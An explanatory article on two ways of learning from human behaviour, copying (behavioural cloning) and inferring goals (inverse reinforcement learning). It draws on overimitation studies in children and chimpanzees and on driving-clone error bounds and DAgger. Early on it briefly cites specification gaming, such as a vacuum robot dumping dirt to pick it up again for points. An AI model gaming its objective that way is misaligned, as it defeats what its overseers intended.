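# Aligning AI by copying people or inferring what they want, and how both fail

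## Two ways to learn from what people do

Learning from human behaviour is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system works out how to act from records of what people do, such as a driver's steering on a stretch of motorway or an answer somebody typed to a question. Researchers call these records demonstrations. A system can copy them, doing in each situation what the person did there, or it can infer from them what the person wanted and pursue that by its own means. The writer Brian Christian compared the two approaches in *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book about the effort to make AI systems do what people want. In an interview published as *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), he sums up copying as "Do what I do."

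Researchers turn to behaviour because people are bad at writing down what they want. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging into heavy traffic. A programmer might reward the car for bringing its speed closer to that of the car alongside and penalise it when the difference grows. But this leaves out how much room to keep behind one car and in front of the next, and each such omission requires another term and more tuning. A machine that maximises a score can also exploit whatever the score leaves out. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot that earns points for picking up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attribute the difficulty to users understanding their own aims only implicitly. A driver may still merge well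 every morning without being able to list everything that makes a good merge.

### Copying the action

Suppose a person comes to the office coffee machine each day, taps it twice on the side, and then makes coffee. The *situation* is everything relevant to what the person does next, such as the machine being idle, the cup being in place, and nobody having tapped yet. An *action* is what the person does next, such as tapping or pressing the button. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent (a person or machine that acts) does in each situation, or the probability of each action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each combination of situation and action, representing how much the agent wants it. An observer can see the actions a policy produces but can't see the reward function.

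Behavioural cloning learns the policy directly, without inferring a reward function. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe it as ordinary supervised learning, the same technique used to train a computer to label photographs. An engineer collects pairs of situation and action from the demonstrations, picks a model (usually a neural network), and adjusts it until its predictions match what the person did. One common version looks for the policy π that maximises the average of log π(action | situation) over the recorded pairs, so the penalty for each pair is −log π(action | situation). If the person did make the first tap, the penalty is about 0.01 when the model gave that tap a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 when it gave it 0.01.

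That sum penalizes the model equally for missing the taps or the button press, because each is an action that followed a situation. It doesn't record that the button press was the goal and the taps were unnecessary. So the cloned policy taps twice and makes coffee.

### Inferring the aim

Planning starts from a reward function and looks for the policy that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting from behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it. People make such inferences early and without instruction. Christian points to children of about 18 months, who will pick up a clothes peg and hand it to an adult who is straining to reach it.

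According to Arora and Doshi, the computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the problem for machines in 1998, partly to model how humans and animals behave. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour and offered three algorithms for it. Two of these need the person's entire policy, while the third needs only a finite set of recordings. "Optimal" means that the person always takes the best available action, a strong assumption that researchers have since put much of their effort into loosening.

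In the classic form of the method, researchers first list the features that a person might care about and write the reward as a weighted sum of them:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a measurable feature and each w is its weight. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited. With inverse reinforcement learning, the robot can instead learn that the expert favours high speed limits and few stop signs, and plan a similar route through streets that weren't in the demonstrations. To find the weights, the algorithm starts from a guess, plans the best policy for that guess, compares the result with the demonstrations, adjusts the weights and repeats.

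The algorithm can do well without finding the true weights. The vector μ lists how much of each feature a policy collects over time, with later amounts counting for less. The policy's total reward is the sum of the entries in μ, each multiplied by its true weight. If the system's μ is within a distance ε of the expert's, and the vector of true weights has length at most 1, the system's total reward is within ε of the expert's, whatever those weights are. This is reassuring while the system stays where the demonstrations took place. Elsewhere, the weights it settled on may matter a good deal, since many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

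For the coffee machine, the list of features might contain cups of coffee and taps. If the system puts all the weight on coffee, it plans its own way to a cup, finds that the taps contribute nothing, and presses the button, as one would hope. But if it puts weight on the taps too, it treats them as something the person wants, so it will look for ways to produce more of them and may keep tapping for hours. A copier can't fail this way, because it taps twice and stops, as the person did.

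### A formula for imperfect choices

Whether the system lands on coffee or on taps depends on what it assumes about how people choose. Real people do not always take the best action, so researchers mostly use a softer assumption, which they call Boltzmann rationality:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The value of an action is its own reward plus the rewards it leads to later. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each available action by the total for all of them gives probabilities that add up to one. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best action. If coffee is worth 1 and going without is worth 0, a person with β = 1 makes coffee 73% of the time and a person with β = 5 makes it more than 99% of the time. Errors in this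 model are random, and errors that lose more value are rarer.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) credits the model to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who published it in 1959. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify the formula by deriving it from only the assumption that a person settles, on average, for a result within some margin of the best. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls this the standard model of human decision-making, and notes that researchers usually fix β at a single number for all the data.

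To infer a wish, a system runs the formula backwards. It calculates how probable the observed action would be under each candidate reward function, and shifts its belief towards the candidates that make the action likely. This can go wrong. In an invented example, coffee is worth 1, β is 10, and the person can either tap twice and brew, or just brew. Under the hypothesis "wants coffee", each tap is a small nuisance that lowers the value by 0.05, so the tapping routine is worth 0.9 and brewing directly is worth 1. The formula then gives the tapping routine a probability of 27%. Under the hypothesis "wants taps too", each tap adds 0.05, so the routine is worth 1.1 and its probability is 73%. Every morning with taps therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "wants taps too" by about 2.7, which compounds to a factor of about 148 after five mornings. A system that initially rated the wish for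 taps 99 times less likely than the alternative would then rate it more likely.

The problem is the model of the person, not the arithmetic. Boltzmann errors are random, so they should vary from day to day, but a habit recurs daily. Since the formula has no term for habit, steady tapping can only count as evidence that the person wants to tap. A designer can avoid this by leaving taps off the list of features, but then the designer has answered a question that the system was meant to answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the formula is useful but argues that accurate inference needs richer models of how people fall short of rationality.

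### The case for each

Psychologists who study how children and apes learn use *imitation* for reproducing the actions of a demonstration and *emulation* for reproducing its result by the learner's own means. The learner who taps and brews is imitating, and the learner who goes straight for the button is emulating. Roboticists use "imitation learning" to cover both behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning, which makes the distinction somewhat less clear.

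One advantage of imitation is caution. CeSIA's *Learning from imitation*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, explains that developers favour it as a guard against specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its goal in a way that nobody intended. A copier does not search for new ways to get a high score. Where it copies well, it does what some person has already done, with consequences that people already know. It also keeps steps whose purpose nobody has explained to it. If the coffee machine has a sticky valve that the taps free, the copier gets its coffee, while the emulator, which skips the taps, does not.

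Imitation limits how far a system can surpass the people it copies. As CeSIA observes, a clone that learns patterns its demonstrator missed must discard that knowledge to keep behaving like the demonstrator. Leike and colleagues likewise expect that following human demonstrations will seldom lead to performance far above human level.

An inferred goal has no such ceiling, and it transfers better to new situations. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the point that a reward function is inherently easier to transfer than a policy, because a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless while the goal stays the same. Someone who wants coffee still wants it when the office buys a machine with different buttons. The goal can also stay the same when the learner has a different body. CeSIA points out that humans, dogs and some robots can all do a backflip, but each has to do it differently.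 In a well-known early success, researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward function to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

Doing better than the demonstrator is hard, though, because a perfectly accurate model of a person also predicts that person's mistakes. A system that aims only for accuracy therefore ends up copying the person. To improve on the person, it has to decide which parts of the behaviour were mistakes, and it cannot do that through prediction alone. Much of the disagreement about inverse reinforcement learning is about whether there is any other way to identify those mistakes.

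### Where engineers use them

Both methods are in everyday use, often in the same product. Robot developers rely heavily on copying. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) surveys a field in which developers train models to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The training combines demonstrations across many kinds of robot with simulated practice and feedback from real attempts.

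Chat models also start by copying people. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and in supervised fine-tuning it does the same with a smaller set of example answers. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, class both stages as behavioural cloning, treating the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

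They classify the stage that often follows, learning from preferences, as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. People compare two answers and pick the better one, and developers fit a reward function to their choices. The usual formula is Boltzmann rationality with two options, in which the probability of picking answer A is exp(β × reward of A) divided by the sum of that term and the same term for B. The developers then train the model to earn a high reward. Comparisons are popular because judging an answer takes less effort than writing one, and the judges don't need to be able to produce the best answer themselves.

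In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) compared copying and inference on the same demonstrations, 4,000 example answers, half for adults and half for children. To copy, they fine-tuned a small open model on the answers. To infer a reward, they trained a classifier to tell the examples from the model's own answers using eight features, including length, helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained the model with the classifier's score as its reward. A judge compared each trained model with the original. Excluding ties, the copying model won 79.0% of comparisons and the inferred-reward model won 72.1%. Copying first and then training on the inferred reward did best, at 85.8%. With only 500 examples, inference won more often than copying, 64.6% to 57.9%, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

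The result suggests that demonstrations contain information that copying alone does not extract. But it has less to do with people than the title implies. GPT-5.1 wrote the example answers and another AI model did the judging, so human habits and lapses had little influence.

### Where people's behaviour misleads

Both methods have trouble with habits and lapses. For example, a person may habitually tap a coffee machine even though the taps do nothing. A system that copies people will tap it too, much as young children copy pointless steps from adults. A system that infers what people want may conclude that the person enjoys tapping.

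Both methods can also fail when the setting changes. On a new machine with a touch panel on its side, two taps might order two espressos, so a policy of tapping twice, which was only pointless in the old kitchen, would waste coffee in the new one. A reward function that fitted the person's behavior every morning in the old kitchen can fail in the new one if it gave weight to something that only happened to accompany the coffee.

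People also act against their own aims. Suppose someone has decided not to drink coffee after noon, to sleep better, but makes a cup at four anyway. A system that copies them learns to make coffee at four. If the system instead infers what they want, it will infer that they value the coffee more than the sleep, and it may start having a cup ready before four.

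## Children who copy useless steps on a puzzle box

Tapping a coffee machine for no reason has a close counterpart in developmental psychology. If an adult shows a four-year-old how to get a sticker out of a box and includes a step that plainly does nothing to help, the child will usually copy that step too. Psychologists call this *overimitation*. *‘Over-imitation’*, by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, reviewed 54 studies of it published between 2005 and 2018. Such experiments can separate what the learner understands about the device from what the learner wants from the person using it, which a record of someone making coffee can't do.

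### The same box, clear and opaque

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) began this line of research by comparing 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with 16 children aged 3 to 4 at nurseries in Scotland. Horner and Whiten built two boxes that were identical except that one was clear and the other opaque. Each had a hole in the top, closed by a bolt, and a hole in the front, closed by a small door. Behind the front hole, a sloping tube held the reward, food for the chimpanzees and a sticker for the children. The top hole was useless because a rod pushed into it only hit a barrier.

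A human demonstrator struck the bolt, removed it and pushed the rod into the top hole. She then opened the door, pushed the rod into the front hole and drew out the reward. Learners watched this three times before their first attempt and once more before each of two further attempts. Later they repeated the procedure with the other box. With the clear box, learners could see the rod hit the barrier. The tube was opaque in both boxes, so learners could not simply aim for the reward.

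Horner and Whiten counted how often each learner put the rod into the useless hole, as a share of all the times they put it into either hole. The medians were:

| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box imitated, then switched to emulation once they could see inside. Those that started with the clear box mostly kept ignoring the top hole when they moved to the opaque one, which suggests they remembered that it was useless. The children imitated throughout, and no difference in their behavior between the two boxes was statistically significant.

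The chimpanzees seemed to understand why the top hole was useless. In follow-up tests, they had to choose between two rakes, only one of which could reach some food. They typically chose correctly 80% of the time, and 75% of the time when a transparent barrier blocked one of the rakes. Earlier research had shown that children of this age can tell which changes to a device matter, so a failure to understand the box probably doesn't explain why they copied the useless steps.

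The children might have been copying to please the experimenter. In a pilot, children told her they thought the game was about copying, and were eager to show her how well they could do it. So in the main experiment she told each child to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, explained that she would not be able to see, and left the room. A hidden camera recorded that the children copied anyway, and typically put the bolt and door back before calling her.

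The groups were small, with six chimpanzees or eight children for each order of boxes, and a human demonstrated for both species. But the contrast has held up. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review of research on apes and children, reports that there is still no evidence that apes copy actions they can see are irrelevant.

### Attempts to stop the copying

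Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, gave the behaviour its name and tried hard to prevent it. They first trained 63 children aged 3 to 5 to spot useless steps. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of ordinary see-through containers, for instance by tapping a jar with a feather and then unscrewing the lid, and asked each child which actions had been necessary. He praised right answers and corrected wrong ones. He then used a mixture of useful and useless actions to get a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar puzzle object, which was also largely transparent. He told the child to get the turtle out however they wanted, and left.

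The training did not stop children from copying the useless steps. On one of three puzzle objects, the odds that a child would work the useless mechanism were 147 times as high among those who had watched the adult open it as among children with the same training who had not. On the other two objects, the odds were about 22 and 5 times as high. Children who had done best in the training copied as much as the others.

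Next the experimenter announced that the study was over and handed out a prize. Then, seemingly in a rush, he asked the child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back for the next participant. The drop in copying was not statistically significant for two of the objects. It was for the third, but the children still worked the useless mechanism four times as often as those who had never seen anyone do it. He warned a new group of 29 children that he might do something "silly and extra, just like the feather", and told them to do only what they had to. They copied about as often as the children who had not been warned.

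The result under time pressure is less certain than the others. Hoehl and colleagues point to a 2015 experiment by McGuigan and Robertson in which children of a similar age copied the useless steps during the session but went straight for the reward once the adults had said it was over.

All of these children knew that an adult had set them a task. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, avoided this by placing a transparent puzzle box among the public games at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, an experimenter posing as another visitor removed the bolt, knocked the rod against the false ceiling under the top hole, then opened the front door and took out a laminated note. She laughed at the note, put it back and moved on to another game. Of the 100 visitors who saw this and then got the note out themselves, 84 performed all or part of the useless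 sequence, compared with 18 of the 121 who got it out without having seen her. Adults copied as readily as children, and 78 of the 84 removed the bolt the same way she had, either pushing or dragging it.

The researchers did not assign visitors to the two groups entirely at random. Some visitors picked to see the demonstration got to the box too early, so the researchers counted them in the comparison group. That seems unlikely to have produced a gap of 84% against 15%. When the researchers asked afterwards, no one in either group said they had suspected an experiment.

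### Confused, careful or sociable

Lyons and colleagues think the children are wrong about how the box works. Under their theory, called automatic causal encoding, a child who watches an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object believes that each of the adult's actions helps cause the result. Warning the child afterward would not help, because the child sincerely tries to do only what is necessary but thinks that includes pulling the bolt.

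The paper's best evidence that children copy useless steps because they think the steps do something comes from a two-part puzzle object called the Igloo. An adult did something useless to one half and then took a turtle out of the other. When a connector joined the halves, children tended to copy the useless action. Without the connector, when the action obviously couldn't affect the other half, they performed it no more often than children who had not watched. If they were copying out of habit or to be sociable, they should have copied it in both cases. The test involved only 29 children, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

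Some children, however, copy steps they openly consider pointless. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) gave 94 children aged 5 to 8 simple tasks with familiar objects. In one, the demonstrator unclipped a box, tapped the lid twice and took out a toy duck, and the experimenter then asked the child to get the duck out as quickly as possible. Across the tasks, 62% of the children copied at least one useless action. Afterwards, the children rated each action on a five-point scale from sensible to silly. They rated the useless actions 1.4 to 2.2 points sillier than the useful ones, and children who had copied a useless action rated it sillier than the other children did.

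That last difference was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). The children also gave their ratings after copying, and performing the tap might have made them realize how silly it was. But if they had mistaken the tap for a cause, they should have called it sensible. Marsh and colleagues suggest that age may explain why their results conflict with the earlier ones, because causal confusion dominates before the age of five and social motives dominate after it. They also describe an earlier experiment in which Kenward and colleagues asked five-year-olds why they were going to perform a useless action. Only 10% gave a causal reason, and the rest could not say why. Young children can't always put their beliefs into words, so this is weaker evidence against causal confusion than it seems.

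A more modest proposal, "copy all, refine later", doesn't assume that the copier holds a false belief. Most deliberate actions have some purpose, so copying all of them at first and dropping the useless ones with experience is a reasonable rule of thumb. The zoo results fit this well, since the visitors had no one to please and even adults copied. Whiten and colleagues also point out that some visitors in every age group left out all the useless steps, which would be odd if the process were automatic.

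If this proposal is right, children should stop copying useless steps when they learn of a better way. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021) tested this with five-year-olds in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*. The children first saw one adult tear up another's picture, and a third adult console the victim with a new one. Then either the culprit or the helper got a marble out of a transparent box using four useless actions and one useful one, and left the child alone with the box. At this stage, the children copied the culprit about as much as the helper. The other of these two adults then showed the direct way, and the estimated chance of a child copying any given useless action fell from 44% to 18%.

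Whether children drop the useless steps also depends on how the adult who shows them a direct method treats them. Hoehl and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which five-year-olds learned a roundabout method from a friendly adult and then saw a second adult use the direct one. The children switched if the second adult had engaged with them but tended to keep the useless steps if she had ignored them, even though her demonstration gave the same information about the box in both cases.

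Findings like this support explanations based on *affiliation*, the wish to be like another person or to get on with them. In an experiment by Nielsen and Blank, which Hoehl and colleagues also describe, children saw one adult open a container with useless actions and another open it without them. One adult then left, and the other handed over the container. Children performed the useless actions if the adult who had used them was still there, but not if she had left. Marsh and colleagues likewise found more copying when the demonstrator was in the room. Children copied an average of 2.9 out of five useless actions after a live demonstration and 1.2 after a video. Autism often involves differences in social motivation, so research on autistic children could help show how much affiliation matters, but some experiments found less overimitation among them and others found no difference.

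Affiliation does not easily explain why children would copy an adult who has just torn up somebody's picture. Nor does it explain why, in the same experiment, the estimated chance of copying was 56% for actions that touched the box, such as pushing a lever that did nothing, and 10% for actions that did not, such as clapping. A child who only wanted to be like the adult could clap as easily as push the lever.

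The remaining explanation is that children take the demonstration as a lesson in how people ought to do things. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out that children should then expect everyone to follow the rule and think anybody who breaks it is making a mistake. Indeed, when a puppet skips the useless step, children often protest that it is doing it wrong, even if it gets the reward. The wish to be liked would not obviously lead a child to correct a third party. In a 2011 experiment by Lyons and others, children even lost race after race against an orangutan puppet because they stuck to the slow method. Hoehl and colleagues wonder whether the children thought the orangutan ought to use that method too, and were playing fair.

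Norms also explain why children copy useless actions that an adult performs after getting the reward, when those actions can't have helped. And they explain why children copy less if the useless action destroys something the experimenter values, since a rule against causing harm conflicts with the rule about the box. The copying at the zoo is harder to explain with norms. Visitors saw one stranger use the box once, without instructing anybody, which gave them little reason to infer a rule. Whiten and colleagues allow that visitors may have felt they "should" copy her, but only in the sense that a method that just worked for someone else is probably a good one.

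None of these explanations fits every result. A rule of thumb to copy seems to best explain why people copy when alone with an unfamiliar device, and norms seem to best explain why older children copy when they have familiar objects and an adult nearby. According to Hoehl and colleagues, children of 23 months copy almost no useless actions on one widely used box, preschoolers copy many, and adults copy nearly all of them. This counts against simple confusion, since people presumably don't become more confused about boxes as they grow up. Culture also matters. Among the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic, children aged 4 to 7 hardly overimitated, though the adults did.

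### When copying is a sound inference

Children can also leave out part of what an adult does. Gergely, Bekkering and Kiraly (2002) showed 14-month-old infants an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her head. Most infants used their own hands instead if the adult's hands had been occupied, but they were more likely to use their heads if her hands had been free. This is known as *rational imitation*. The adult presumably has a reason to use her head when her hands are free, but has no choice when they are occupied.

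The same reasoning can justify copying a step without knowing its purpose, if the person demonstrating it knows the machine. Suppose an observer of the coffee machine thinks there is a 20% chance that the taps matter. A technician who knows the machine always taps if the taps matter, and taps out of habit 10% of the time if they don't. After seeing the technician tap, the observer should raise that estimate to 71%, since 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.71. A newcomer trying things at random is equally likely to tap either way, so the newcomer's taps leave the estimate at 20%.

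Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Children’s Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, built a model of this kind and tested it on preschoolers. The child in the model weighs up hypotheses about which sequences of actions make a toy play music, using Bayes' rule:

P(hypothesis | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

The last term represents the child's prior expectations that few sequences will work and that adults seldom waste effort. With the settings that best fitted the children's behaviour, the initial chance that any given sequence is a cause is 31% for three actions, 10% for two and 3% for one.

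Suppose that squishing, pulling and then shaking the toy makes it play, and so does flipping, pulling and then shaking it. The cause could be either full sequence, just pulling and shaking, or shaking alone. The model predicts that children will pull and shake the toy 34% of the time, choose each full sequence 28% of the time, and just shake it 9% of the time. But if the second sequence fails, neither pulling and shaking nor shaking alone can be enough, because the second sequence included both actions. The first full sequence is then the only possible cause left.

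In the experiment, children saw five different three-step sequences, and the toy played only when the last two steps were a particular pair. The experimenter told one group of 27 children that she did not know how the toy worked. Ten of them copied a full sequence that had worked, and seven performed only the pair, which they had never been shown on its own. She told another 27 that it was her toy and that she would show them how it worked. Fourteen of them copied a full sequence, and none performed only the pair. The remaining children in both groups did something else.

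To account for this, Buchsbaum and colleagues add a term for how the demonstrator chooses what to show. A helpful expert who knew that two steps were enough would have shown only two, so her third step suggests that the toy needs three. On this account, children who overimitate are reasoning soundly about a teacher, even if their conclusion is false. With the settings from the first experiment, the model's predictions for the second correlated with what the children did at r = 0.99, although the comparison covers only a handful of proportions.

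Some of the other evidence doesn't fit this account well. Lyons's experimenter spent the whole training phase performing actions that he called silly, so children who were keeping track of his reliability should have trusted him less. In a 2012 study by Wood, Kendal and Flynn, five-year-olds copied adults more than they copied other children, but whether the demonstrator claimed to know the task made no significant difference. The model also covers only beliefs about what makes the toy work, so it can't explain why a child would tap a box and then call the tap silly. It shows that copying useless steps can be based on a sound inference and that children sometimes make that inference, but not that the inference explains most overimitation.

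### Doubts about the method

The disagreements may come partly from the experiments themselves. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) argue in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation* that researchers design and score these tasks so differently that it is often hard to tell whether two results differ because of the children or the method.

They start with the tasks, most of which use a puzzle box with a prize inside. A stranger usually gives the demonstration. Researchers often say that overimitation helps to pass on rituals and customs, but rituals seldom end with a prize. Children who help to prepare bread for the Day of the Dead are making an offering to their ancestors, and no visible result shows whether they did it properly. Children also learn customs like this from parents, siblings and grandparents, and experiments that compare familiar with unfamiliar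 demonstrators have given mixed results.

Another weakness is that researchers commonly record only whether a child performed an action, not how many times, in what order or how exactly. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times after a demonstration. On a yes-or-no scale, that child gets the same score as one who twisted it once. Such scales also make it hard to distinguish imitation from emulation. In a study by Lyons and colleagues, an adult used an awkward handle to make a useless turn of part of a puzzle object. Of the children who copied the turn, 78% found an easier way to do it. They reproduced a pointless result in their own way, which is closer to emulating each step than to imitating the adult's movements.

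Small details of the setup can matter too. A prize may lead children to focus on winning it, and "do it however you want" may not mean the same to a child as "go on, just give it a try". Children also ask questions and comment during a session, and papers rarely report how the experimenter responded. Marin and colleagues want researchers to report these details and to choose tasks that suit the community they study.

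These criticisms weaken the explanations more than the basic finding. People copied useless steps in Scottish nurseries, in American laboratories and at a zoo, and comparison groups that saw no demonstration rarely performed those steps. Choosing between the explanations depends on subtler comparisons, such as whether children stop copying when they think the session is over, and a different prompt or prize could change those results in either direction.

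### From children to machines

A system trained by behavioural cloning is in much the same position as a chimpanzee with the opaque box. It can't see which actions produced the result, so it has to copy everything or guess which steps to leave out. (Driving software faces a related problem in working out what made the driver brake, and roboticists have built tests on the puzzle-box research.)

Repeating the same demonstration doesn't help a learner tell which steps matter. If the taps come before every cup of coffee, a thousand recordings are no more informative than one about whether the taps are needed. When Buchsbaum and colleagues showed children the same successful three-step sequence three times, 20 out of 27 copied it in full and only one tried the last two steps alone. Variation helps, such as a morning when somebody forgets to tap and the coffee comes out anyway. Trying things out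 can also help. Hoehl and colleagues report that children who had explored a box for themselves were less likely to pick up useless steps from a later demonstration. A machine could similarly practice in a simulator or on the real device, but it would then be doing more than copying.

Children may copy useless steps to please someone or because they think there is a proper way to open the box, whereas a cloned policy copies them because its training penalised every departure from the record. Nielsen and Blank could change what children did by changing which adult stayed in the room. That would make no difference to a cloned policy unless the recordings included who was present and people had behaved differently depending on who was there.

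The social motives also make it harder to infer what children want. A child who pulls out a useless bolt may want only the sticker and wrongly think the bolt has to come out, or may want to get the sticker in the proper way. The child's action is the same in both cases. A system that relied on that action alone could not determine whether to pull out the bolt when helping the child with a new box.

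## Cars that learn to drive by copying people

A driver adjusts the steering several times a second, and each adjustment changes what the driver sees next. A car that learns by copying drivers therefore has to handle the results of its own earlier actions, and it can fail even if it predicts a driver's actions almost perfectly. It can drift into positions that no driver demonstrated, or learn to brake in response to the wrong cue. If the driver rolls through stop signs, a car that copies the driver faithfully will too.

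### Small errors on a long drive

Engineers worried about drift from the start. In *ALVINN* (1989), Dean Pomerleau described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its inputs were a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and readings from a laser range finder, and its output was one of 45 directions, from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the direction that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. Training took half an hour, while other groups at the university had spent many months tuning conventional software to a similar standard. The van then drove along a 400-metre path through the campus woods at half a metre per second.

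The artificial pictures showed the road from many positions, so the network learned how to get back to the middle. Pomerleau wanted to use a human driver instead, but someone who drives well stays in the middle and never demonstrates a recovery. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes how he used software to create the missing views. As a person drove, the software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, and changed the recorded steering to what would bring the van back from there. Together with the original image, this gave 15 examples for each moment of driving. After about five minutes of watching someone drive at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at 20, the van's top speed, and handle stretches of road it had never seen.

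Without the shifted images, small mistakes can compound. Suppose the clone steers slightly too far left, leaving the car 20 centimetres from the driver's usual line. The view from there is rare in the recordings, so the clone's next prediction is less reliable and may take the car further left, where the view is rarer still. The engineers would not have noticed this in training, because they measured the clone's errors only in positions the driver had visited.

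Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the clone's error rate, meaning how often its action differs from the driver's, averaged over the situations the driver meets. Let T be the number of steps in the trip, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is as bad as possible. Then

cost of clone ≤ cost of driver + T²ε

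With an error rate of 0.001 and a trip of 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 100² × 0.001 = 10. If the car recovered immediately from each error, the extra cost would be only 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

The worst case is when the errors come early. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10% chance of error at the first step and none afterwards. One trip in ten then goes wrong immediately and stays wrong for all 100 steps, so the average is 0.1 × 100 = 10 wrong steps per trip. If errors are equally likely at every step and the car never recovers, the average is about 5.

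The bound soon stops being useful as trips get longer. At 1,000 steps it allows 1,000 extra mistakes, or one at every step. A system that steers five times a second takes that many steps in less than three and a half minutes. Better training can lower the error rate, but a trip ten times as long needs a rate a hundred times lower to keep the same guarantee.

### Asking the driver again

Pomerleau's trick works for a van that is slightly off centre, but nobody can fake a camera image for every situation a clone might get into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed finding those situations by letting the clone drive. Their method is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

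1. Record an expert driving and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let that policy drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

If an early policy heads for the ditch, the expert answers each of those moments by steering away, and the next policy learns from those answers. The expert can also share the driving in the early rounds, so that the data doesn't fill up with situations a better policy would never reach.

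The guarantee improves too. If ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover with an added cost of at most 2, the bound for 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001 is 0.2. However, an error rate that low may be harder to achieve in the strange situations a learner gets into. Some mistakes, such as driving off a cliff, are also impossible to repair. When such mistakes are possible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than before.

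Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. A person demonstrated the steering, and the learner chose a steering angle five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and gave no examples of recovering from mistakes. After five rounds of training, with one lap of new data per round, DAgger's kart almost never fell off, and after 15 rounds it never did. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually blends the learner's policy into the expert's, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

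A second test used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a plain clone that failed to jump in time and got stuck against one hadn't learned how to get out. DAgger's policies also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert's answers then taught them to jump free.

A game can reset the kart after every fall, but it would be reckless to let a half-trained policy make mistakes on a public road just to gather training data. It is also awkward for the expert to say how they would have steered a car that isn't responding to them.

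### When errors compound and when they don't

For years, researchers took the T² bound as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain cloning can do much better with the logarithmic penalty that most developers already use.

Their argument looks at the chance that the clone departs from the driver at any point on the trip. Until the first departure, both are in exactly the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is driving. Errors measured on the driver's recordings are then a fair guide to what happens when the clone drives. A departure can cost at most R, the largest total reward at stake on the trip. For a driver who always does the same thing in the same situation, the result is

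shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where the shortfall is how much less reward the clone earns than the driver, n is the number of recorded trips, |Π| is the number of policies the learner is choosing among, and δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. With a million candidate policies, a δ of 0.05 and 1,000 recorded trips, the shortfall is at most 0.14 of R.

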